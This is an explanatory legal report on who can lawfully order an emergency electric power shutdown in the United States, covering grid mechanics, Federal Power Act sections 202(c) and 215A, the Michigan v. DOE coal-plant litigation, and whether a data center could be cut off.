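# Legal authority to order emergency shutdown of electric power

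## Who can switch off electricity, and what a lawful order needs

Legal authority to order an emergency shutdown of electric power comes from statutes, regulations, utility terms and court decisions. Together they determine who may order a shutoff, on what facts, against whom, for how long and at whose cost. The usual reason for a shutdown is trouble on the grid, such as too little generation on a hot evening, a cyberattack or a line that might start a wildfire. Officials may also want to cut power because of what a customer is doing with it, and a recent example is a data center running dangerous AI. Legislators wrote most of the statutes to deal with grid problems.

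Government officials can rarely shut off electricity themselves. To cut power to a building, they usually have to order a company to do it, and the right company depends on where the switch is along the power's route to the building.

### From the power plant to the customer

A power plant generates electricity at about 25,000 volts. A transformer raises that to as much as 765,000 volts for transmission, and another, at a substation, lowers it to between 4,000 and 13,000, according to the University of Idaho's *Energy Sustainability*. High voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires. That loss grows with the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy. From the substation, circuits called distribution feeders carry the power along streets and roads. A last transformer lowers the voltage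 to 120 for household sockets, as Lehigh University's *Transporting Electricity* describes.

Each stage has its switches. The heavy ones are circuit breakers, which can interrupt a full current safely, and control-room staff can open most of the large ones remotely. Ownership varies from place to place, but the usual pattern is this:

| Where the switch is | Who usually owns it | Who operates it | Who loses power when it opens |
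|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant's connection to the grid | Plant owner or transmission company | Plant staff or the transmission control room | Often nobody, if other plants can make up the loss |
| Each end of a transmission line | Transmission company, often a utility | Its control room, under the grid operator's direction | Often nobody, because power takes another path |
| Start of a distribution feeder | Distribution utility | The utility's control room | Everyone on the feeder |
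| Substation serving one large site | Utility, customer or both | Each on its own side | That site |
| Meter and main switch of a building | Utility owns the meter, customer the main switch | Each its own | That building |

A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across a region, and it mostly cuts power by instructing utilities to do it. PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, works this way across all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), an emergency plan that federal regulators later mostly rejected, kept the same arrangement. PJM would have told utilities how much demand to remove in each area, and the states and utilities would have identified the large customers affected. National Grid's *Where does electricity come from?* lists around 3,000 distribution providers in the United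 States, with more than 150 million customers between them, so an order can easily go to a company that cannot cut the power itself.

### Why the grid has to balance, and who goes dark

Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so plants have to generate it at the moment customers need it, as the University of Idaho explains. Batteries now help, but only for a few hours at a time. The large spinning generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and in North America they hold the current at 60 cycles a second. When customers draw more power than the plants put in, the difference comes from the generators' momentum, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

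Automatic controls then raise the output of plants that have spare capacity. If that capacity runs out, the frequency keeps falling until protective equipment disconnects generators to save them from damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out a whole region. Operators prevent this by load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid in balance. A sudden drop in demand is also dangerous. If a 1,000-megawatt site disconnects in an instant, generators speed up until the controls slow them down, which is a good reason to warn the grid operator before ordering a very large site cut off.

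How narrowly a utility can cut power depends on the wiring. Opening the breaker at the start of a feeder cuts power to everyone on it, so shutting off a warehouse this way also shuts off a clinic on the same feeder. Crews can sometimes isolate part of a feeder with switches further along, and many modern meters let a utility disconnect a single home or shop remotely, but an order that names only a feeder covers all its customers.

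An ordinary feeder could not serve a very large site. At 13,000 volts, a site drawing 50 megawatts would need roughly 2,200 amperes, while a typical feeder carries a few hundred. At 138,000 volts, the same site needs about 210. Such customers therefore tend to take power from higher-voltage lines through their own substations. The utility can cut off one of these customers alone by opening the breakers on every line that feeds its substation, often two lines. A data center of a few megawatts may well share a feeder with its neighbors. On-site generation can keep a site's machines running after the utility disconnects it.

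The legal term "large load" refers to a single site with very high electricity demand, but it has no agreed size threshold. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) generally used 20 megawatts in a proceeding that began in October 2025. The grid operator PJM uses 50 megawatts, and some laws use 75.

### Washington and the states

American law divides authority over electric power between the federal government and the states. State commissions once did nearly all the regulating, but they had no power over transmission across state lines, and no federal rules covered it. Large holding companies grew in this regulatory gap. In 1935 Congress responded by passing the law that created the modern Federal Power Act. *The Federal Power Act (FPA) and Electricity Markets* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) describes this history.

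Section 201 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*, gives the federal government authority over the transmission of electricity in interstate commerce and its sale at wholesale, meaning a sale to anyone for resale. Unless the Act specifically provides otherwise, this authority does not cover power plants, local distribution lines or lines used only for transmission within one state. States regulate retail sales to the people and businesses that use the power. FERC, an independent commission within the Department of Energy, does most of the federal regulating. In most of Texas, state regulators oversee the wholesale market too, because the grid there has so little connection with neighboring grids.

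A single breaker at a big data center can matter to both state and federal governments. The data center buys electricity for its own use, so it is a retail customer, and state regulators generally approve the tariff, which sets the terms on which its utility serves it and may disconnect it. But the line into its substation may well be part of the interstate transmission system, which the federal government regulates.

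Section 201 also exempts many of the utilities that own switches, including city and state utilities and many electric cooperatives, unless a provision of the Act specifically refers to them. Congress listed sections that apply to them anyway, including Section 215A, which can be used once the President identifies a grid security emergency (an attack on the grid or a geomagnetic storm). The list omits Section 202, which contains the Energy Secretary's emergency power, so whether the Secretary can command a city's own utility is open to dispute.

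Data centers that ask for as much power as a town have strained the boundary between federal and state authority. In October 2025 the Department of Energy claimed that connecting large loads to the transmission system "falls squarely within" FERC's jurisdiction. FERC declined to decide the point in a case about data centers beside power plants, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*. Its December 2025 order affirmed the states' exclusive authority over the terms of retail sales, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. But in June 2026 FERC told six grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or add to them. It had never before asserted jurisdiction over the connection of retail customers, the Washington Examiner reported in *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

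PJM's emergency plan would have cut power to certain new large loads before other customers. PJM had tried to respect the states' authority by leaving the detailed retail plans to them, according to the American Public Power Association. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's large-load package, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC wrote that parts of the plan "appear to dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in T&D World, *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*).

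The objection was to who decided which customers would lose power first. FERC commissioner David Rosner thought that data centers without critical functions should be cut off before ordinary customers, but that state regulators had to write the rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The dispute continues, and in November the grid operators filed new proposals on large loads, including some on flexible demand, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

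### Supply, reduce, disconnect, permit

The authority to order a power plant to run is separate from the authority to order a factory to stop, and a statute may grant one without the other. The loose phrase "emergency powers over the grid" can obscure this distinction.

An order to supply tells someone to generate or deliver electricity. The best-known recent example involves J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan. The state commission and MISO, the grid operator for 15 states, had approved its closure, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). A week before the plant was due to close in 2025, the Department of Energy ordered the owner and MISO to "take all measures necessary to ensure that the Campbell Plant is available to operate", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The Department acted under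 section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. It is unclear whether that language also lets the Department order someone to stop delivering electricity.

A curtailment order requires a customer to draw less power from the grid. The customer chooses how, and under PJM's plan a data center could have complied by starting its own generators. A disconnection order requires someone to open the switches and de-energize the site. It normally binds the utility and works whether or not the customer cooperates.

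A permission makes it lawful for a company to do something it is willing to do, or protects it from liability for doing so, but does not compel it to act. A Department of Energy emergency order for PJM, in effect from October 13 to 16, 2026, required certain plants to run and also permitted PJM to use backup generation as a last resort before declaring the gravest level of grid emergency, T&D World reported. A tariff that lets a utility disconnect a customer is also a permission, so it doesn't help an official if the utility would rather keep the customer.

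### Five questions to ask of any order

Whatever the country and whatever the statute, a lawyer checking a shutdown order has the same things to find out:

1. Who may give the order?
2. What facts must exist first?
3. Who can be commanded, and to do what?
4. How long does the order last, and who reviews it?
5. What follows from disobedience?

An invented order shows how much hangs on the answers:

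> The Governor finds that demand for electricity in Marlow County will exceed supply by 60 megawatts this evening. Marlow Electric Company shall disconnect the Ridge Road data center by 5 p.m. and keep it disconnected until 11 p.m. The company may appeal to the state utility commission. The penalty for disobedience is $25,000.

The governor can lawfully order a shutdown only if a law grants that power. If the US Energy Secretary had signed the same order, the company's lawyers would first ask whether any federal authority covers the supply of electricity to a retail customer.

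The order's finding must also meet the statute's requirements. The shortage is a forecast, so a statute that requires an existing shortage would not support the order at 4 p.m. Courts do examine whether such findings are justified. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) defended a later Campbell order that rested on a shortage of electricity and of generating facilities in parts of the Midwest. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit rejected the Department's reading of "emergency" and vacated an order that had kept the plant open. If the governor's real worry was what the computers at Ridge Road were doing, a finding of a power shortage would look like a pretext, and a court could set the order aside for that reason.

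The command binds only Marlow Electric, not the data center. If the data center's backup generators start a few seconds after 5 p.m. and its computers never stop, nobody has disobeyed. If another company owns the breakers on the incoming line, Marlow Electric may have no breaker to open. And if Ridge Road is a small site that shares a feeder with a clinic, Marlow Electric may be unable to obey without cutting off the clinic too.

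Six hours is too short for an ordinary appeal, so any review will probably come after power is restored and deal with legality and money. Longer orders can also expire before a court rules. A 202(c) order that conflicts with environmental law is limited to 90 days, but the Department can renew it any number of times, according to the National Law Review. The Department first ordered Campbell to stay available in May 2025 and issued a further order that August. The court ruled more than a year later.

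Obeying the order could cost Marlow Electric far more than the $25,000 fine if the data center sues for its losses and wins. Section 202(c) protects a party that complies with an order, even if a court later sets the order aside. The governor's order offers no such protection, and the company's lawyers would want to know before 5 p.m. whether state law does.

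## Emergency orders by the US Secretary of Energy under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders about electricity without first asking a state, a court or the President. Congress passed it in 1935, chiefly to keep power flowing during wars and shortages. Cutting power off is nearly the opposite of that purpose, and it is doubtful that the wording allows it. Lawyers have fought harder over what counts as an emergency. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, defined the term narrowly in September 2026, and the Department of Energy is still contesting that definition.

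### War, shortage and "other causes"

The Secretary may issue orders "[d]uring the continuance of any war in which the United States is engaged". This clause doesn't require a finding that electricity is short, and it doesn't define war. Congress last declared war in 1942, so an order under the clause today would raise the question of whether an undeclared conflict is enough. The Congressional Research Service report *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists the events that led to orders since 2000, and none of them was a war.

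In peacetime the Secretary must first determine that "an emergency exists" because of one of these causes:

- a sudden increase in demand for electricity
- a shortage of electricity
- a shortage of facilities to generate or transmit it
- a shortage of fuel or water for power plants
- "other causes"

Although "other causes" is broad on its own, courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list to cover only things similar to the items before it. Every earlier item on this list leaves customers without enough electricity. The Senate committee that reported the bill in 1935 had in mind wartime shocks and crises such as drought, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). On the narrower reading, a cyberattack that disables power plants qualifies because it causes a shortage, but a factory's dangerous use of electricity does not qualify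 when supply is plentiful.

The Department's own regulation, 10 C.F.R. 205.371, also defines an emergency in terms of shortage, as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", which may follow a breakdown of equipment. Under the regulation, poor planning can also result in an emergency, but the Department expects the company concerned to arrange a lasting solution. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department explained when it adopted the rule in 1981 that a utility could rely on federal help during an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself".

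### Whether a power to require delivery includes a power to forbid it

Once an emergency exists, the Secretary may require temporary connections of facilities and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". Interchange means exchanging power between neighboring systems. Suppose the Secretary, instead of a governor, ordered Marlow Electric to disconnect the Ridge Road data center for the evening. No reported decision appears to settle whether any of those words would authorize the order.

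A lawyer for the Secretary would start with the discretion the section gives the Secretary to require whatever delivery will, "in its judgment", best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. In a shortage, directing electricity to some customers means withholding it from others. If Marlow Electric has 300 megawatts and its customers want 360, an order to deliver all 300 to homes, hospitals and the waterworks leaves nothing for Ridge Road. The lawyer could add that forbidding delivery to Ridge Road only makes explicit what the order already implied.

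The Department has also read section 202(c) to cover work that it does not mention. In May 2025 it ordered Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around certain transmission lines. Clearing vegetation is neither generation nor delivery, but it helps delivery continue. Opening a breaker to save the rest of the grid arguably does the same. The Congressional Research Service describes the power as reaching "almost any change to the operation of the U.S. electricity system".

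The data center's lawyer would reply that every action the section names involves producing electricity or getting it to someone. The section mentions "connections" but not disconnections, and stopping a delivery would not ordinarily be called a delivery. The causes of emergency that the section lists also support this reading, since the usual remedy for a shortage is more supply.

The data center could also cite the D.C. Circuit's 2026 decision, which described section 202(c) as a limited authority "to briefly compel generation or interconnection". The court did not rule on disconnection, which was not in dispute. But it also read the section in light of state authority, and the states regulate retail service. A federal order to cut off one retail customer would intrude on that authority at least as much as an order to keep a power plant open.

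Past practice also supports the data center's position. According to the Congressional Research Service, the orders issued between 2000 and 2024 either required certain generators to run or temporarily connected the main Texas grid to its neighbors. The Service found no order on the Department's website that told a generator to curtail, meaning to produce less or stop. Grid operators routinely give that instruction when local lines cannot carry all the power. If the Department has never used section 202(c) even for this, an order to disconnect a customer would depart further from past practice.

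A paper described on the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation proposes a rule of interpretation, called authority-matching, that would make the step harder still. Courts would presume that a broad emergency statute adds no new power where a more specific statute would ordinarily cover the action. A customer could then point to state laws on disconnection or, if someone had attacked the grid, to section 215A of the Federal Power Act. The rule is only a proposal, so it does not bind judges.

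The data center has the stronger argument from the text of section 202(c) if the order only cuts off its power. The Secretary would have a stronger legal case for an order that required delivery to particular places during a real shortage and left the utility to shed load elsewhere to comply. Even then, the utility or the state would normally choose who lost power, and might not choose Ridge Road. The Secretary can also ease the load by ordering generation, and the Department has issued several such orders covering customer-owned backup generators.

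### How the Department issues an order, and who must obey

The Department can act on a complaint or on its own motion, "with or without notice, hearing, or report", according to the National Law Review. Traditionally, a grid operator or utility has asked for help first. In June 2025, for example, a utility expecting very high demand in a heat wave requested an order and received one that lasted less than two days. The 1981 regulations set out what such a request must contain.

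Section 202(c) does not list who must obey an order. The Department has addressed orders to grid operators, private utilities and Puerto Rico's government-owned power authority. It is less clear whether city utilities must obey, because of their exemption in section 201. In early 2026 the Department issued orders to two city utilities in Florida, Lakeland Electric and the Orlando Utilities Commission. Both had asked for the orders, so neither had a reason to test the exemption, as an unwilling city utility might.

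Section 202(c) sets no fixed time limit for an order that is consistent with environmental law. Orders that conflict with environmental law have a renewable 90-day limit. Congress added this limit in 2015 because a plant owner could face both a federal order to run and a pollution permit that prohibited running. The amendment in effect waives federal, state and local environmental rules for the emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service, such an order may apply only during the hours needed to meet the emergency, and the Department must keep it consistent with environmental law as far as practicable and minimize environmental harm.

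Orders that let power plants exceed pollution limits can apply for a few hours or for nearly two years. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, the Department let one coal unit and 16 gas units exceed their limits if the grid needed them, but only for four hours on each of two days. In Virginia, two coal units needed relief from mercury limits until a transmission project was complete, so the Department repeatedly renewed an order that ran from June 2017 to March 2019.

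Anyone challenging an order must follow section 313 of the Act, which allows 30 days to request a rehearing. If there is no action on the request within another 30 days, it counts as denied, and the objector then has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. Section 313 refers to "the Commission", which the Department of Energy interprets as meaning itself in these cases, so objectors must first take their complaint to the agency that issued the order.

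A rehearing request does not suspend the order, so an objector who wants it stopped in the meantime has to ask for a stay. The Michigan Attorney General's *Request for Intervention, Rehearing, and Stay* sought one against an order of May 19, 2026, on the ground that Michigan and its people would otherwise suffer irreparable injury. A company that violates an order can face civil penalties under section 316A of the Act of up to $1 million a day, before adjustment for inflation.

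### From storms to plant closures

The Congressional Research Service counted 39 events for which the Department of Energy used section 202(c) between 2000 and October 1, 2026. Of these, 23 were weather-related, and more than half occurred in 2025 or 2026. The number of orders is higher because one storm can affect several utilities and the Department can extend an order. Winter Storm Fern led to 20 orders in early 2026, and the National Law Review counted 61 orders in two years. Records before 2000 are less complete, but one compilation found 29 uses, 22 of them connected with World War II.

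Some of the recent growth comes from hot weather and from grid operators asking for help more often, but much of it reflects a change of policy. On April 8, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14262, which required the Department to speed up emergency orders when a grid operator forecast that it would have to interrupt supply to prevent a complete grid failure. The Department also had to develop a method for finding regions at risk of shortage and a protocol for identifying the power plants critical to those regions. It then had to keep those plants available by every lawful means, including section 202(c). The policy covered plants above 50 megawatts, according to the National Law Review.

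The President declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. That declaration didn't by itself meet the test in section 202(c), which requires the Secretary to determine that an emergency exists for one of the causes in the statute. Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) notes more generally that a presidential declaration may make powers in other statutes available, but that those statutes often have their own conditions.

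In July 2025 the Department published its assessment of the national grid. It projected that demand would rise by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with data centers responsible for about half the increase. The expected time each year in which demand exceeded supply would rise from 8.1 hours to 817 if announced plant closures went ahead, and to about 270 if no plant closed. These figures measured how much new capacity the country might need. The Department cautioned that they were not forecasts of blackouts, because grid operators would not let demand grow so far beyond supply. They are therefore weak evidence that any particular place is about to run short.

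By then the Department had begun ordering plants to stay open. The Congressional Research Service identifies seven plants whose planned retirement it delayed:

| Plant | State | Fuel | First order |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell | Michigan | Coal | May 23, 2025 |
| Eddystone | Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | May 30, 2025 |
| Centralia | Washington | Coal | December 16, 2025 |
| R.M. Schahfer | Indiana | Coal | December 23, 2025 |
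| F.B. Culley | Indiana | Coal | December 23, 2025 |
| Craig | Colorado | Coal | December 30, 2025 |
| Stanton | Florida | Coal | June 4, 2026 |

The first six had a combined capacity of about 4.4 gigawatts, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026), a running log of the orders. The relevant grid operators do not appear to have asked for any of the seven. The operators for Campbell and Eddystone had approved those closures without identifying a reliability risk. However, PJM, which runs the grid around Eddystone, publicly supported the Eddystone order after the Department issued it.

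These orders had no close precedent. The Virginia coal units had also run for well over a year, but they were filling in until a particular transmission project was finished. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) argues that the administration used a power meant for war and sudden emergencies to stop old coal plants from closing. It argues that the administration also moved authority toward the President and away from FERC, the expert agency that Congress put in charge of electricity markets and grid reliability.

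### Michigan v. Department of Energy

The Campbell plant's owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years planning to replace it with new and expanded sources. Michigan's utility commission examined the plan in a year-long contested proceeding with dozens of parties. The commission and the grid operator, MISO, both concluded that the replacements would keep the system reliable.

The Department first justified ordering the plant to stay open by citing the risk of shortfalls in the summer of 2025. It relied on an assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. NERC had found an elevated risk in MISO's region when demand was high or power plants produced little. But in the same assessment, NERC found "adequate anticipated resources" for peak conditions, and MISO had secured enough capacity for the summer through its auction.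 The Department later gave a second reason, that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations asked the D.C. Circuit to set the order aside. Rives (2026) reported that at the May 2026 hearing, the judges pressed lawyers for all sides on what counts as an energy emergency and what justifies federal intervention. According to Canary Media, Judge Robert Wilkins asked Michigan's lawyer whether climate change was an emergency, since people might need to act now to prevent devastation later. The lawyer answered that the Department should use section 202(c) only when nothing else was available, and that regulators had other ways to deal with long-term problems.

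Under a broad reading of section 202(c), a slow-moving risk would count as an emergency. A later administration could then cite climate change to order solar farms to keep running, just as the current one cited future demand to keep coal plants open. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar possibility.

A three-judge panel ruled unanimously against the Department on September 11, 2026. Courts once often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The judges therefore decided for themselves what "emergency" means. Judge Cornelia Pillard's opinion for the panel drew on the section's text, its place in the Act and its history.

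The court relied on dictionary definitions of "emergency" and concluded that an emergency demands immediate action, which a vague possibility of an electricity shortage does not. The harm can still be some way off if someone has to act now to prevent it. In the court's example, a deteriorating nuclear plant that could cause a serious outage in three years would qualify if work had to start immediately and the Department had reason to believe that the state could not or would not act in time.

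The structure of section 202 also supported a narrow reading. Subsection (a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily across a region. Subsection (b) lets FERC order a company to connect to others and sell or exchange electricity, but only when a state commission or a utility applies. Subsection (c) comes last and needs no application, so the court saw it as the last resort. If the Department could use it for problems that ordinary planning or subsection (b) could solve, the limits Congress put on federal power elsewhere in the Act would mean very little.

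States have decided for almost a century which power plants to build and which to close, and the Federal Power Act preserved that authority. The D.C. Circuit found that the federal government had previously used section 202(c) for short crises such as wartime blackouts and extreme weather, not as a substitute for state planning.

The court concluded that section 202(c) covers only threats to the grid's reliability that the Department itself must deal with immediately. An order requires an urgent need for something close to last-resort action and circumstances that call for the federal government to take it. The Department must find that the responsible state "has not and will not timely take steps" to prevent an unacceptable risk, according to the opinion as quoted in the National Law Review.

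The court found that neither of the Department's reasons met the test. The Department had not specified how severe the summer shortfall might be, when or where it might happen, or how likely it was. The five-year risk was even further from an emergency, because states and regional bodies deal with that kind of problem in their normal planning. The court also warned that keeping a plant open outside the market can lower the price that new plants expect to earn, which discourages companies from building them. The judges wrote that the Department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

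The court vacated the order rather than sending it back to the Department for a better explanation, because no explanation could supply authority that the Department lacked. Vacating the order caused no disruption, since it had already expired. The judges did not need to address the other objections that the states and environmental groups had raised.

### What the ruling leaves open

The decision should not much affect the usual kind of 202(c) order. When a grid operator asks for help hours before a heat wave, it can usually estimate the size and timing of the shortfall, and its request is good evidence that it has run out of ordinary measures. The Department may find it harder to act against a state's wishes, because it would have to show that the state was failing to deal with a real risk, and states often disagree with the federal government about which risks are real.

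The court rejected the Campbell order because the reasons given for it did not amount to a legal emergency. The court did not have to decide how closely judges should review a detailed, well-supported prediction of a shortage, and the case involved neither a war nor an order to cut off power. Still, an order to disconnect a customer would now face two obstacles. The actions listed in section 202(c) may not include disconnection, and the court tied "emergency" to harm from an inadequate supply of electricity, so there may be no emergency under the section if the only danger comes from what the customer is doing.

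On October 26, 2026, the Department asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel was wrong to read section 202(c) as requiring deference to what states do (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request, arguing that the panel had weakened the Department "at a hard moment for the grid" (quoted in Lotshaw, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Michigan and the environmental groups opposed the request, saying that the Department had misread the ruling (Mehta, 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*).

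Meanwhile, the Department issued another Campbell order, which took effect on November 15, 2026, and runs through February 12, 2027, according to FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available*. The Department said a federal study of the severe cold in early 2026 showed the need for plants that can generate on demand. That may be true of coal plants in winter generally, but under the panel's test the Department would also need to identify a particular shortfall and explain why Michigan would not deal with it in time. The announcement didn't mention the court's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*.

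CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* counted the new order as the seventh for Campbell and described it as defiance. That is less clear legally, because the court vacated only the first order, from May 2025, and separate challenges to four of the extensions were still pending when it ruled. Under the federal appellate rules, a timely request for rehearing also normally delays the mandate, the formal step that puts a judgment into effect. But the new order relies on the view of "emergency" that the panel rejected, so it will probably be struck down too if the ruling stands and someone challenges it.

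According to Benesch, the Department's deadline to ask the Supreme Court to take the case is December 10, 2026, 90 days after the September decision. Under the Supreme Court's Rule 13, if a party makes a timely request for rehearing, the 90 days run instead from the day the appeals court denies the request or, if it grants rehearing, from its new judgment.

Congress could settle the meaning of "emergency" itself. Two bills would narrow the power, according to the Congressional Research Service. The No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act (S. 4337) would let the Department delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency. It would also require the Department to consider the effect on customers' bills before extending an order. The Energy Bills Relief Act (H.R. 7977) would limit the power to emergencies that already exist or will occur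 within six months. It would end every order after 90 days, including those that raise no environmental conflict, and require the Department to disclose the cost of compliance. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027. As the Research Service summarizes them, neither bill addresses whether the Secretary can order power cut off.

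## Powers that start with the US President

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act would let the US Secretary of Energy order a utility to cut off power, which section 202(c) probably does not allow. The Secretary can use it only after the President identifies a grid security emergency in writing, and only an attack on the grid or a solar storm qualifies. Other statutes let the President ration scarce goods, freeze foreign property or stop power plants from burning certain fuels. Each of these powers could affect who gets electricity, but none is a general power to shut it off.

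### What counts as a grid security emergency

Congress passed section 215A in December 2015 as part of the FAST Act, a transportation law with several provisions to protect the power system, according to the Department of Energy (2018). The definition in the U.S. Code treats physical attacks separately from electronic threats and solar storms. For an electronic threat or a solar storm, it has three elements:

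1. a malicious act that uses electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy from a device that can disable electronics), or else a geomagnetic storm, in which solar activity disturbs the Earth's magnetic field
2. the potential of that act or storm to disrupt electronic devices or communications networks that are essential to the reliability of critical electric infrastructure
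3. disruption of those devices or networks, with "significant adverse effects" on reliability

A physical attack qualifies if it strikes the infrastructure directly and has significant adverse effects on reliability.

The President can act before any damage occurs, because "imminent danger" of these events is enough. But the danger has to extend to the grid's reliability, so an imminent attack that would do the grid no serious harm is not a grid security emergency.

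Critical electric infrastructure means the parts of the bulk-power system whose loss would harm national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The bulk-power system is roughly the transmission network, its control systems and the generation that keeps it reliable. It excludes local distribution lines. But the Secretary can designate sites that are critical to defense and vulnerable to losing outside power, and section 215A also protects any electric infrastructure that serves those sites, including local feeders. This protection applies only in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., so it excludes bases in Hawaii.

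Most causes of regional blackouts fall outside the definition of a grid security emergency, including heat waves, hurricanes, fuel shortages and honest mistakes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If the update had instead crashed the grid's control rooms, the President could not have declared a grid security emergency, because nobody acted maliciously.

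### From the President's directive to the Secretary's order

The President starts the process by giving the Secretary a written directive or determination that identifies the emergency. The Secretary can then issue orders without notice or a hearing, as under section 202(c). The President must promptly send Congress the contents of the directive or determination and the justification for it.

Section 215A lets the Secretary order any emergency measures that the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of the protected infrastructure, whereas section 202(c) lists the actions that the Secretary may require. If an attack had disabled several power plants, the Secretary could order Marlow Electric to disconnect the Ridge Road data center to keep the rest of the grid in balance. The same order would be unlawful if its real purpose was to stop activity at the data center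 that had no effect on the grid.

An order can apply to three groups:

- the Electric Reliability Organization, which is NERC
- the regional entities that enforce NERC's reliability standards
- "any owner, user, or operator" of the protected infrastructure in the United States

The last group includes grid operators and transmission companies. City utilities are not exempt here, though they arguably are from section 202(c). Marlow Electric would be covered if it owned or operated part of the bulk-power system, such as the breakers on a high-voltage line into Ridge Road's substation.

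Whether the Secretary could command the data center itself is less certain, because the section does not define "user". A site that takes 200 megawatts straight from a transmission line uses that line in the ordinary sense of the word, and Congress listed users separately from owners and operators. But the provision on recovering costs refers to electricity or services "sold by such owners, operators, or users", which suggests that Congress was thinking of electricity companies. NERC has also mainly enforced its standards against such companies. No court appears to have decided the point. It would matter most for a data center with on-site generation, where the Secretary would want to command the customer directly because opening the utility's breakers would not stop the machines.

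An order expires after 15 days at most. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the President determines in writing each time that the emergency continues or that the measure is still required. The second ground covers cases such as an attack that is over in an hour but damages transformers that take months to replace.

Congress gave the Department of Energy 180 days to write procedures, and the Department took just over two years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), the President's directive triggers a meeting of the Emergency & Incident Management Council, a Department group chaired by the Deputy Secretary. The council sets up task groups, assigns the work of consulting industry and other governments, and makes recommendations to the Secretary. Consultation takes place only as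 far as practicable, and the Secretary may replace any of these steps if an emergency calls for different ones.

Under the procedures, a company should ask for clarification immediately if an order is unclear or conflicts with what is technically feasible on the grid. It can also ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary alone decides whether to suspend the order in the meantime. The Department may demand a detailed account of what the company did to comply.

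The normal rehearing process of the Federal Power Act also applies, but a 15-day order may expire before anyone can complete that process and go to court. If a case reached court, the judges would probably interpret the definition for themselves, as the D.C. Circuit did with "emergency" in the Campbell case. They would be more reluctant to question the President's judgment about who had attacked the grid and how, particularly if the evidence was classified.

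Actions a company takes to comply with the order do not count as violations of the Federal Power Act or NERC's standards. The law also treats them as compliance with a 202(c) order, so that section's protections apply too. Courts do not have to dismiss claims of gross negligence, however. FERC must set up a way for companies to recover substantial, prudent compliance costs that their rates or market prices do not cover. If the infrastructure serves a designated defense site, the site's owner or operator pays the full extra cost.

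No President appears to have identified a grid security emergency, so the power remains unused. Government and industry have rehearsed its use in GridEx, an exercise NERC runs every two years.

### Three tests of the definition

The central case for section 215A is an attack in which intruders take over a transmission company's control room and begin opening breakers. The attack is malicious, uses electronic communication, and targets control systems essential to the grid. The President could also act before any breaker opened if the attack were imminent.

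In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening breakers at regional distribution companies. An identical attack in the United States might not qualify as a grid security emergency, because local distribution is outside the bulk-power system. The President would have to show a danger to the transmission network or to a designated defense site. The timing of a threat can also be a problem. US agencies warned in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had gained access to the networks of critical infrastructure, including energy companies, so that it could disrupt them in a future crisis. That threat is serious but may not count as imminent until such a crisis begins.

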